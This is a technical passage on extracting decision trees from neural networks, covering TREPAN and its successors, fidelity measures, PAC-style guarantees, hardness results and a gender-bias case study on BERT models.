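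His own evidence is the similarity of the two profit curves from the last section. They come from a simulation in which a trader bets the full amount each day on the predicted direction and pays a small cost for switching. The best tree learned directly from the data finished about ten percentage points below both the network and TREPAN's tree. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because profit depends on how far the exchange rate moved, and gains and losses on the disputed days can cancel out. A plot of the network's predictions on those days would have been more direct evidence.

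This network also may not have learned much. Craven compared accuracies on the single test set with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. The network was more accurate than a rule that repeats yesterday's direction, with a p-value of 0.07. A tree can follow a network closely even if the network predicts poorly.

### Elevators: errors where the choice hardly matters

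The second network, by Robert Crites and Andrew Barto, controls elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. For each situation it estimates the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and the car takes the action with the higher value. TREPAN's tree for this network has four internal nodes and 14 literals.

Craven built the tree from situations with downward traffic only, then tested it on 30 simulated hours of each of three traffic patterns. Fidelity was 89.4% for downward traffic, 90.8% for a mixture of up and down, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic as in the mixture. The network's values for the two actions were almost equal in most of the disagreements, and the tree nearly always matched the network when one action was clearly better.

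This is stronger evidence than the profit curves because it shows how the network rated the actions in the disputed cases. However, only one of the tree's five leaves gives "stop", and the thesis does not report how often the network stopped. If both models chose each action half the time, 89.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.79. If both chose "continue" 90% of the time, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.41.

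The test situations also came only from runs in which the network controlled the elevators. A controller's decisions affect which situations come next, so if the tree were in control, the situations would gradually differ from those in the test, and small errors could add up. A tree meant for use as a controller should therefore be tested by letting it run the elevators and measuring how long passengers wait.

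Both cases suggest that a disagreement should count for less when the network is nearly indifferent. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses a measure that does this for models that output probabilities. If $f(x)$ is the network's probability for a class and $g(x)$ is the surrogate's, the disagreement is the average squared difference

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

over the evaluation distribution. Suppose the network gives a patient a 51% probability of disease and the tree gives 49%. Ordinary fidelity counts this as a full disagreement, but it adds only 0.0004 to the sum of squares. If the network gives 99% and the tree gives 55%, fidelity counts an agreement, while the squared difference is 0.19. TREPAN's leaves hold classes, not probabilities, but one could store the network's average output at each leaf and use that as $g(x)$.

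### Inputs unlike the test set

Fidelity measured on one range of inputs may not hold on another. The elevator tree kept its fidelity under new traffic patterns, but other models can lose theirs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict house values in California and fitted a linear model to imitate it, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes for both. Fidelity here is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's output that the linear model reproduces. It was about 0.65 on new districts from the same income range and about the same in the richest 10%, but only 0.29 in the poorest 10%.

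The richest districts also show that fidelity can stay stable while accuracy changes. The network's typical error there was 0.93, compared with 0.52 in the middle range. The linear model was much less accurate than the network in the middle range but more accurate in the richest districts.

A single leaf can also have high fidelity overall but low fidelity for some of its inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs reach a leaf and the network gives 950 of them the leaf's class. If 100 of the inputs are women over 70, and 40 of the 50 exceptions are among them, the leaf's fidelity is 95% overall but only 60% for those women. *ReasonX* therefore estimates fidelity again whenever a user narrows a leaf's conditions. It draws 10,000 points uniformly from the narrower region, runs the original model on them, and reports the share that get the expected class. This works only if the conditions fix every discrete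 feature and limit every continuous one.

Uniform sampling ignores the dependencies between features, so this estimate can differ from the fidelity on real data. *ReasonX* acknowledges this but argues that a narrow region may contain too few real examples for a reliable estimate. TREPAN's instance model would be a reasonable compromise, since it at least matches the distribution of each individual feature. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends telling the reader where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable, which is another reason to print the fidelity beside each leaf.

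### Faithful without being more accurate

A faithful tree may not capture whatever makes the network more accurate than a tree learned from the data. A tree that disagrees with the network on 6% of inputs can be up to 6 percentage points less accurate, and the network's whole lead may be smaller than that. On all of Craven's six data sets except heart disease, the share of disagreements is larger than the network's lead over C4.5.

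For heart disease, the network was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than C4.5, and TREPAN's trees were 8.6 points more accurate than C4.5. For promoters, the network's lead was 5.6 points and the trees' lead was 2.4.

Eshbaugh reports a starker case, with a network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear model fitted to the network's output reproduced it with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Measured against the true costs, the scores were:

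| Model | $R^2$ against true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model learned from the data | 0.78 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The last figure seems inconsistent with the method. Eshbaugh defines the surrogate as the best linear approximation to the network in squared error. If it were, the gap of 0.11 between the two linear models would be the part of the network's error that is linear in the features. The network's total error is only 0.13, so adding a linear correction would lift its $R^2$ from 0.87 to about 0.98. That would be surprising for medical bills. It seems more likely that the surrogate was not quite the best fit or that something differed in the scoring.

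A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on that figure. With enough data, a linear model trained on the true costs predicts them as well as any linear model can. A linear surrogate therefore cannot score above about 0.78, however closely it follows the network, and the network's advantage lies entirely in the 8% of its output that the surrogate misses.

Trees differ from linear models here because tree learners rarely find the best tree. Greedy search on a few hundred examples leaves room for improvement, and the network's labels and extra query instances can help TREPAN find a better tree. Comparing the accuracy of TREPAN's tree with that of a tree learned directly from the training data shows whether they did.

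### Different trees, same answers

A tree's fidelity is no evidence that the order of its tests reflects the network's priorities, because trees with different structures can give the same class for every input. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent. In the simplest case, a tree that answers "yes" only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true can test either feature first.

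In the heart disease tree from the last section, the two splits after the root can also be swapped without changing any of the tree's answers. The first checks whether the exercise test is normal and the second whether there are no coloured vessels, and the tree gives "disease" if either condition fails.

Some common measures of a feature's importance differ between the two trees. Gini importance, for example, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce impurity. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, if the four combinations are equally common, the feature tested second gets twice the importance of the feature tested first. Measures that depend only on the inputs and outputs, such as the drop in accuracy after shuffling a feature's values, are the same for both trees.

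McTavish and colleagues counted how often this happens among good trees. They found every tree of depth three or less whose score was within 0.02 of the best, where the score combines the error rate with a penalty for each leaf. They then removed trees with pointless final splits and counted the distinct functions that remained.

| Data set | All trees | Without pointless final splits | Distinct functions |
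|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

One way to recognise equivalent trees is to rewrite each one as the shortest set of "and" rules joined by "or". Two trees are equivalent exactly when this form is the same. The literals in an M-of-N test have no order, which removes some of the arbitrariness in how a tree is written, but the order of the nodes is still arbitrary.

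The last column may matter more for extraction. These trees predict the true classes rather than a network's labels, so the counts don't carry over directly. But if a network's labels behave similarly, dozens or thousands of trees could give different answers with almost the same fidelity, and TREPAN would return only one of them. Extracting several trees with different random samples and looking for the tests they share is an easy way to judge how much of the structure to trust.

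### Stricter tests for a surrogate

Some recent work asks a surrogate to pass several tests at once. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied large networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They proposed a simple rule for each network's predictions. For one network, TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by how much attention the network pays to each row at one layer. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

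- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's
- its kappa with the network is at least 0.8 on held-out data
- it still holds after an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network named in the rule

The rule for TabPFNv2 met the joint standard on 40 of 49 data sets, and the rule for a second network, TabICLv2, met it on 43. The best rule for a third network, Mitra, fell short because its accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Biloš and colleagues describe the thresholds as conventional, and small shifts in the correlation and accuracy thresholds changed the counts by only a few data sets.

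Craven's trees would have mixed results on the two conditions that can be checked from his tables. Four of the six sets of trees come within 3 points of the networks' accuracy, while the NETtalk trees miss that limit by 0.3 points and the promoter trees by 0.2. Kappa cannot be calculated because he does not give the class counts. But with two classes it cannot reach 0.8 unless fidelity is at least about 90%, so the promoter trees and the exchange-rate tree would fail whatever the counts were.

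A TREPAN tree doesn't refer to any part of the network, so the condition about interventions does not apply directly, but a similar check is possible on the inputs. The heart disease tree never uses age or cholesterol, so one could change only the age of each test patient, run the network again, and count how often the predicted class changes. If it changes often, the tree has left out something the network relies on, even if the two agree on 96% of real patients.

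*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, finds that two models can make similar predictions while relying on different parts of the input. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level of the analysis it will be used for. Agreement on held-out examples is enough for predicting the network's answers, but anyone who wants to know which features the network uses should change those features and see what happens.

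## Putting a statistical guarantee on the agreement

The fidelity a user measures on a test set is an estimate, and a statistical guarantee limits how wrong it can be. For a finished tree, one can guarantee that the true fidelity is within, say, 2 percentage points of the measured figure. This takes a few thousand queries and works for any kind of tree. A different guarantee would be that the extraction algorithm will almost always find a faithful tree, whatever the network. That is much harder to get, and nobody has proved a useful guarantee of this kind for TREPAN.

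### Testing a finished tree

Let $F$ be the tree's true fidelity and $\hat F$ the share of $n$ random inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Hoeffding's bound limits the probability that the two differ by $t$ or more:

$$P\big(|\hat F - F| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2} .$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted chance of error, $\delta$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2} .$$

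For a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.689 ÷ 0.0008, or about 4,600 inputs. It does not depend on the number of features, the size of the tree or the type of split, so it applies to TREPAN's M-of-N trees as well as any others.

The bound is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true fidelity is. Going by the standard error, about 370 inputs are enough for the same margin if fidelity is around 96%. Exact binomial limits are as rigorous as Hoeffding's bound and usually much tighter when fidelity is high.

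*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided version of the bound. Its surrogates are automata, simple machines that read a sequence one value at a time, but the statistics are the same as for trees. The method draws 600 new sequences and accepts an automaton if it disagrees with the network on at most 30. Hoeffding's bound then gives a fidelity of at least 90% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation from the same counts gives about 93%.

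The inputs must be new, independent draws. If a user tests a tree, changes it and tests again, each test is another chance for a poor tree to pass by luck. Hong and colleagues draw a new sample for every candidate and point out that the error probabilities still add up. Their experiments allow ten rounds of 600 samples, so by this reasoning the fidelity guarantee for a whole run holds with only 50% confidence. Raising this to 95% would take about 1,060 samples per round.

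The same addition of failure probabilities can be applied to TREPAN's nested trees. If all 31 trees exist before the test, about 8,900 inputs are enough to bound every tree's fidelity to within 2 percentage points at once, and the user can then pick any of them.

The guarantee covers only the distribution the inputs come from, so a test on 4,600 query instances guarantees nothing about real patients. With all 303 heart patients as a test set, Hoeffding's bound would give a margin of 7.8 points.

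### What PAC learning would guarantee

The usual framework for guarantees about algorithms is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown target function $f$ and returns a hypothesis $h$. The error of $h$ is the probability that $h(x) \ne f(x)$ for an input from the same distribution. A class of functions is PAC learnable if some algorithm achieves

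$$P\big(\text{error}(h) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every target in the class, every distribution and every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ is there because a finite sample never shows the whole distribution, and $\delta$ covers the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of the target, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

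In extraction, the target is the function the network computes, so the error is one minus the fidelity. In his thesis, Craven examined whether results from this field could show how much computation TREPAN needs to reach a given fidelity, but he found none that settled the question.

One candidate was an algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler for yes-or-no features. It is efficient if the target is a tree of fixed rank, where rank measures how bushy the tree is. A chain of tests has rank 1 however long it is, while a full tree with four levels of tests has rank 4. The running time grows exponentially with the rank, and the user of a network does not know in advance what rank would be needed. For a target with $s$ leaves and $n$ features, Moakhar and colleagues give the time as $n^{O(\log s)}$.

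Bshouty's algorithm, another candidate, uses membership queries, which suit extraction well. It also uses equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a complete hypothesis and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample. A network cannot answer equivalence queries, but a check on enough random examples can replace them. The algorithm is efficient for all decision trees over yes-or-no features, but it outputs a three-level formula of "and" and "or", not a tree. Its running time also depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, which may be enormous even if a small tree would match the network on 95% of inputs.

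Craven also objects that PAC guarantees require examples from the true distribution, while TREPAN draws most of its examples from an estimate of it. He still regards the estimate as a reasonable heuristic, and using a large enough collection of real unlabelled examples avoids the problem.

### Weak and agnostic learning

Weak learning assumes instead that, for every distribution over the inputs, some available split predicts the network's answer with an error of at most $1/2 - \gamma$, slightly better than guessing. Kearns and Mansour proved that, under this assumption, slightly modified versions of C4.5 and CART can reach any accuracy by adding splits. Craven liked this result because it allows continuous features and does not require the network's function to be expressible as a small tree. He thought the analysis could be extended to TREPAN.

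M-of-N splits make the assumption easier to satisfy. Single-feature splits can violate it, as with the earlier network that outputs "yes" when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true. But for each of the four combinations of values, some M-of-N test is wrong only on that combination. The rarest combination has a probability of at most 1/4, so some M-of-N test always has an error of at most 1/4. TREPAN's greedy search might still miss that test, and its rule against using a feature in several M-of-N tests might forbid it lower in the tree.

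The weakness is the number of splits, which *Scalable and Provably Accurate Algorithms for Differentially Private Distributed Decision Tree Learning* (2020) gives as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2)} .$$

This grows extremely fast as the advantage $\gamma$ shrinks. Blanc and colleagues also note that Kearns and Mansour's analysis does not relate the tree's size to the size of the best possible tree.

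Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption that the target belongs to a known class. The learner has to find a hypothesis whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error in its own class $H$:

$$\text{error}(h) \le \inf_{g \in H} \text{error}(g) + \varepsilon .$$

Craven argues that this is the right notion of success for extraction, because a user might want the most faithful tree with at most five nodes, however faithful that turns out to be. The T2 algorithm, by Auer and colleagues, achieves this for trees with two levels of single-feature tests. But such trees are often too small, and T2 was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 data sets. Versions for deeper trees run in $O(n^d m^{d-1}\log m)$ time for $n$ features, $m$ examples and $d$ levels. With 57 features and 10,000 examples, each extra level multiplies this bound by 570,000.

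Craven left open which of these frameworks best suits extraction, and under what minimal assumptions TREPAN, or a modified version of it, is an efficient learner.

### Why a general guarantee is unlikely

Later results suggest that no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest faithful tree. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) considers a target that some tree of size $s$ computes exactly. It shows that finding a tree of size $s$ that is wrong on at most a small constant share of inputs is NP-hard, even if the learner can query the target freely. The problem stays NP-hard if the learner has a complete description of the target and the distribution, so the difficulty is computational and doesn't come from missing information.

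Their proof builds a function from a graph. In its simplest form, the function outputs "yes" when the input marks exactly the two ends of one of the graph's edges. Anyone can answer queries about this function by looking at the edges. But the size of its smallest tree depends on the graph's smallest vertex cover, the smallest set of points that touches every edge, and finding that set is NP-hard. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result to learners that may return a larger tree than the target.

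These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every network and distribution, unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms. The networks people train in practice may be easier.

Queries still help when the output need not be a tree. Bshouty's algorithm uses them to learn decision trees efficiently in that setting, while *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that learning from random examples alone is hard, assuming that a lattice problem used in cryptography is hard.

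Using the network's internal activations can help more. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) assumes that the network implicitly computes a small tree, and that each partial path of that tree is a linear function of the activations. An algorithm can then recover the tree in polynomial time if all combinations of the yes-or-no features are equally likely. For other distributions, the time can grow exponentially with the tree's depth. The method worked on networks that Boix-Adserà had trained to compute decision trees, but most networks probably do not compute a small tree. It also loses TREPAN's main convenience, which is needing only the network's outputs.

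### How TREPAC works

TREPAC, the algorithm in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, keeps the network as an oracle and aims for a more limited guarantee. It handles networks with two classes and works as follows:

1. Choose the maximum number of internal nodes and the number of disagreements to accept, $k$. Calculate the sample size $m$ from these.
2. Draw $m$ inputs from the chosen distribution and have the oracle label them.
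3. Take a leaf from the queue and split it with the single-feature test that leaves the lowest entropy.
4. Put each child in the queue if it has more than its share of the $k$ disagreements.
5. Stop when the queue is empty, the tree reaches the size limit, or the tree disagrees with the oracle on at most $k$ of the $m$ inputs.

TREPAC draws its whole sample at the start, whereas TREPAN draws more inputs at deeper nodes. The TREPAC paper mentions TREPAN's approach as future work. This is difficult because inputs drawn to reach a particular leaf no longer come from the distribution that the guarantee covers.

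The main theorem concerns a finite set of possible trees, $H$. It requires $m \ge k/\varepsilon$ and

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k .$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every tree in $H$ that disagrees with the oracle on at most $k$ of the $m$ inputs has fidelity of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Because this guarantee holds for every tree in $H$ at once, TREPAC can use the same inputs to grow the tree and to certify it.

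The inputs must be independent draws from the distribution on which fidelity matters. The paper also assumes that some tree in $H$ matches the oracle exactly, which is rarely true when the oracle is a neural network. The bound on unfaithful trees holds without this assumption, but $H$ may then contain no tree with few enough disagreements for the guarantee to apply. In that case TREPAC returns a tree without a guarantee.

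Here is one of the paper's own settings. There are 22 yes-or-no features, the tree has three internal nodes, $k$ is 10, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The paper takes the number of possible trees to be $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion. The logarithm of the fraction is the sum of four parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| $\ln 3^{22}$ | 24.17 |
| $\ln 11$ | 2.40 |
| $\ln 0.2^{-9}$ | 14.48 |
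| $\ln (1/0.1)$ | 2.30 |

The sum is 43.35. Adding $k$ gives 53.35, dividing by 0.2 gives 266.8, and adding $k$ again gives 277 inputs. If the tree disagrees with the oracle on at most ten of them, its fidelity is at least 80% with 90% confidence.

The published proof has a gap. One step replaces $m$ with its smallest permitted value, $k/\varepsilon$, on the side of the inequality where this weakens the requirement. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution nevertheless confirms that 277 inputs are enough in this example.

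The paper's count of trees, $n^{22}$ for $n$ internal nodes, is a bigger concern. Counting every arrangement of 22 features and two leaf classes gives only about 850,000 trees with three internal nodes, so the paper's figure is large enough in that case. With 18 internal nodes, the same method gives about 4 × 10³⁸ trees, against the paper's 4 × 10²⁷. Many of those trees compute the same function, but the paper does not show that its smaller figure is large enough.

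To set the number of internal nodes, TREPAC uses Kearns and Mansour's bound with $\gamma = 0.5 - \varepsilon$, or 0.3 here. This amounts to assuming that a single split always agrees with the oracle on 80% of inputs, which is already the target fidelity. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so in practice the user picks the tree size by hand. The values tried in the paper, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, give 3, 6, 10 and 18 nodes, while a constant of 1 would give about three trillion.

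### Gender bias in BERT-based models

The paper applies TREPAC to four language models that fill in a missing word (BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large). The design follows a 2023 study by Blum and colleagues, who extracted logical rules from the same models. Every sentence follows one template, such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the model's answer is "she" or "he", whichever has the higher probability. The five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations make 360 sentences and 22 yes-or-no features.

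With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the theorem gave these sample sizes:

| Internal nodes | $k=0$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 204 | 277 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 353 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 336 | 409 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 474 | 546 |

Trees needed 18 internal nodes to match all four models perfectly on the sample, and at least ten to stay within five disagreements. With so few possible sentences, the paper could also measure fidelity on all 360. For ten nodes and 409 inputs, the averages over ten runs were:

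| Model | Fidelity on the sample | Fidelity on all 360 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| BERT-base | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The trees were far more faithful than the guaranteed 80%, but not every run qualified for the guarantee. For RoBERTa-base, the number of disagreements on the sample averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so at least one run must have exceeded the permitted ten. At least one BERT-base run must have exceeded it too.

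Occupation was the most important feature in the trees, followed by birth period and location. The rule that "nurse" leads to "she" made up half of the common rules the paper lists. "Industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" led to "he" and made up 18%, 16% and 12%. These findings agree with those of Blum and colleagues. They show a bias in how the models complete this one template, and the guarantee does not cover other sentences.

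### Is the guarantee of practical size?

The sample sizes are small enough to label, but the guarantee added very little in this study. Six of the 16 sample sizes are larger than the full set of 360 sentences. Labelling 409 random draws took about 11 minutes for the smaller models and 21 for the larger ones. Labelling each sentence once would have taken less time and given the exact fidelity. A guarantee of 80% is also weak, because a tree that always answered "he" would reach 87.5% if the model answered "she" only for nurses.

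Stricter settings are practical on larger problems. Counting trees as above, about 1,030 inputs guarantee 95% fidelity with 95% confidence for a tree with ten internal nodes and 22 features, provided that the tree matches the network on every input in the sample. The hard part is finding such a tree. If some disagreements are unavoidable, testing the finished tree on new inputs requires a much smaller sample than bounding the fidelity of all ten-node trees. To bound fidelity to within 2 percentage points, a single fixed tree needs about 4,600 inputs, while covering all ten-node trees takes about 65,000.

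TREPAC tests only one feature at each node, so it does not use M-of-N splits. The theorem would still apply with them, because it requires only a finite set of trees, and its bound depends on the logarithm of their number. With 22 features there are at most about 7 × 10¹¹ M-of-N tests. For three internal nodes, no disagreements and the paper's values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the standard bound rises from 80 inputs with single-feature tests to 443 with M-of-N tests. TREPAN uses far more inputs, 10,000 at each node, but all 443 would have to come from the true distribution.

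### Agreement on every input

Testing a sample of inputs can never prove that a tree and a network agree everywhere, because they may differ on an input that nobody tried. Proving complete agreement requires access to the model's internals, and can still be hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that two single decision trees can be compared in polynomial time by inspecting their leaves. But Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, proved that checking whether a tree and an ensemble of trees agree everywhere is NP-hard.

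An ensemble can represent a logical formula with one small tree for each clause. Adding enough trees that always vote "no" makes the ensemble output "yes" only when every clause is true. This ensemble matches a single leaf marked "no" exactly when the formula can never be true, so checking whether they match solves the satisfiability problem.

The smallest exactly matching tree can still be found in many practical cases. The thresholds in an ensemble divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble gives the same answer throughout each box. Vidal and colleagues searched over these boxes and found the smallest matching tree for various real data sets. They think exact agreement is usually out of reach for neural networks. A compromise is to require it only where real data is plausible.

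## Changing the kind of split

The size a tree needs to match a network faithfully depends on how much each split can express. An M-of-N test suits a network that effectively counts conditions, but many networks compute something else. Most of TREPAN's successors therefore still query the network but use different splits. Some return to testing one feature at a time, which is easier to read. Others use weighted sums of features, or send an input partly down both branches, to match the network more closely.

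### ExTree: TREPAN's sampling with ordinary splits

Darren Dancey, David McLean and Zuhair Bandar introduced ExTree in 2004. It keeps TREPAN's relabelling and sampling but uses C4.5's splits. A continuous feature gets a threshold, and a discrete feature gets one branch for each value. ExTree chooses between splits by gain ratio.

Splits with many branches quickly reduce the number of examples in each branch. After tests on two positions of a DNA sequence, each branch holds only about a sixteenth of the examples. ExTree can use such splits because it adds new inputs to every branch.

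Ordinary splits also simplify sampling. The path to a node limits each feature to a range or set of values, so ExTree can restrict each feature's distribution to those values and draw the features independently. ExTree therefore avoids the bias in TREPAN's DrawInstance routine, which comes from choosing which literals of an M-of-N test to satisfy.

*Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) gives an example of how new inputs improve a threshold. The best threshold is 0.5, but the nearest training examples on either side are at 0.4 and 0.8, so a learner that takes the midpoint splits at 0.6. Adding inputs at 0.45 and 0.6 moves the split to 0.525.

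Unlike TREPAN, ExTree has no limit on tree size. It splits until every node contains a single class or no further split is possible, then prunes the tree as C4.5 does. *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, Bandar and McLean, 2007) tested ExTree on 12 standard data sets, including iris flowers, zoo animals and diabetes patients, repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times. ExTree's trees were generally more accurate than C4.5's, but they were large, and on many data sets their predictions differed from the network's on a substantial share of examples.

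Dancey and colleagues did not run TREPAN on these data sets, so their results don't show whether dropping M-of-N tests helped. Craven's comparison of TREPAN with and without these tests is better evidence, and TREPAN did better with them for the same number of nodes.

### ANN-DT, DecText and a fuzzy version of TREPAN

ANN-DT, published by Schmitz and colleagues in 1999, changes how the tree chooses a feature. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe it as similar to CART, with artificial examples that the network labels. One version of the method looks at how the network's output changes between pairs of inputs. As Li and colleagues explain, it starts from the absolute variation of the network's function $f$ between two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$:

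$$v_{ij}(f) = \int_{x_i}^{x_j} \left|\nabla f(x)\cdot u\right| dx ,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the straight line between them. This adds up every rise and fall on the way. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back to 0, the two ends have the same output but the variation is 2. A feature's significance is the correlation, over many pairs, between this variation and how far the two inputs differ in that feature. ANN-DT splits on the most significant feature and picks the threshold that leaves the least variance in the outputs on each side.

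This can find features that information gain misses. Suppose the network's output is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true, and a third feature, $x_3$, has no effect. If all eight combinations are equally common, every feature has a gain of zero. Among the 28 pairs of combinations, those that differ in $x_1$ have an average variation of 1, against 0.67 for those that don't, and the averages for $x_2$ are the same. For $x_3$ the averages are 0.75 and 1, so its correlation is negative. ANN-DT would therefore start with $x_1$ or $x_2$, while an ordinary learner would have to choose arbitrarily among all three.

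The method works for networks that predict quantities, but its oracle must return a number and not just a class. The straight line between two real inputs may also pass through inputs that could never occur.

Boz's DecText (2002) also builds C4.5-style trees. It has a new way of dividing continuous features into ranges and, according to Li and colleagues, four ways of choosing splits, all meant to raise fidelity. It prunes to find the simplest tree with the highest fidelity. Fidelity alone would be a crude way to choose a single split, though. In the earlier example of a network that outputs "yes" when at least two of three features are true, the tests $x_1$ and 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$} both give a fidelity of 75%. Information gain is higher for the second (0.311 bits against 0.189), which leaves one branch with only "no" inputs.

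According to Li and colleagues, Faifer and colleagues added more heuristics to TREPAN for generating artificial examples and made its tree fuzzy, so that an input can belong partly to both branches of a split. Suppose membership of "old" rises steadily from 0 at age 50 to 1 at age 70, and the two leaves give disease scores of 0.2 for "not old" and 0.9 for "old". A patient aged 59 is 45% old and scores 0.52, and one aged 61 is 55% old and scores 0.59. An ordinary split at 60 would give them 0.2 and 0.9. The fuzzy tree is less sensitive to small changes near the threshold, but the reader has to combine several paths to get an answer.

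### X-TREPAN and the question of several classes

TREPAN's leaves hold classes, so it cannot directly imitate a network that predicts a quantity. For exchange rates, Craven reduced each prediction to "up" or "down". Karim and Zhou (2015), in *X-TREPAN*, do much the same with more classes. For a network that predicts body fat, their tree chooses between "toned", "healthy", "flabby" and "obese". Li and colleagues credit Rangwala and colleagues with a similar extension. Replacing quantities with classes in this way loses their order, so mistaking a toned person for an obese one counts no more than mistaking a toned person for a healthy one.

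X-TREPAN also accepts networks in which some connections skip a layer. These connections should not affect the algorithm, which uses only the network's outputs. The change seems to be in the file format, so that the program can load and run such networks.

Karim and Zhou compared X-TREPAN with C4.5 and with the version of TREPAN that tests single features. Their tables of true and predicted classes give these counts:

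| Data set | Cases | X-TREPAN correct | Single-feature TREPAN correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 63 | 61 | 58 |
| Outages | 75 | 64 | 57 |
| University admissions | 1,602 | 1,155 | 1,153 |

(The body fat table for TREPAN adds up to only 62 cases.)

This is weak evidence. Even if TREPAN was never right where X-TREPAN was wrong, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25 for body fat and 0.5 for admissions, so only the result on outages could be significant. For outages, the text gives accuracies of 92% for X-TREPAN and 84% for TREPAN, but the counts work out to 85% and 76%. C4.5's reported accuracy was 91%, so if the counts are right, C4.5 may have beaten X-TREPAN.

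Karim and Zhou do not report fidelity, so it is unclear how well any of the trees imitates its network. They also leave TREPAN with M-of-N tests out of their experiments, and they do not describe any change to the sampling or the split search that would explain higher accuracy. The experiments show that sorting outputs into classes is workable, as Craven's exchange-rate tree had already suggested.

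The original TREPAN can handle more than two classes, though Burkart and Huber mistakenly write that it is limited to binary classification. Craven applied it to telephone faults, which have three classes, and to NETtalk, which has five. Its M-of-N tests have two outcomes, but its leaves can hold any number of classes.

### Slanted boundaries

All these trees except the fuzzy one have to approximate a slanted or curved boundary with steps, because a test on a single feature cuts the input space at a right angle to that feature's axis.

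In the earlier example of a network that outputs "yes" when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$, with both features uniform between 0 and 1, the boundary is the diagonal of a square. The best tree with five leaves is a chain of four tests, and an input leaves it at the first test it passes:

| Test | Answer if it passes |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ below 0.2 | no |
| $x_2$ below 0.4 | yes |
| $x_1$ below 0.6 | no |
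| $x_2$ below 0.8 | yes |
| (everything else) | no |

Each leaf is wrong on one small triangle beside the diagonal. The triangle's two short sides are 0.2 long, so its area is 0.02, and the five together cover 10% of the square. With $L$ leaves the short sides are $1/L$, and the disagreement is

$$\varepsilon = L \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{L}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2L}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} .$$

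The tree needs 5 leaves for 10% disagreement, 50 for 1% and 500 for 0.1%. The number grows faster if the boundary slants across more features. With $d$ of them, it grows like $1/\varepsilon^{\,d-1}$ as the disagreement $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so with three features, halving a small disagreement takes about four times as many leaves.

Curved boundaries cause the same problem. Dancey uses the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 0.8$, which a small network can learn. A tree with four tests, at −0.8 and 0.8 on each feature, produces a square boundary. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 on each feature, the square and the circle classify only about 89% of them the same way.

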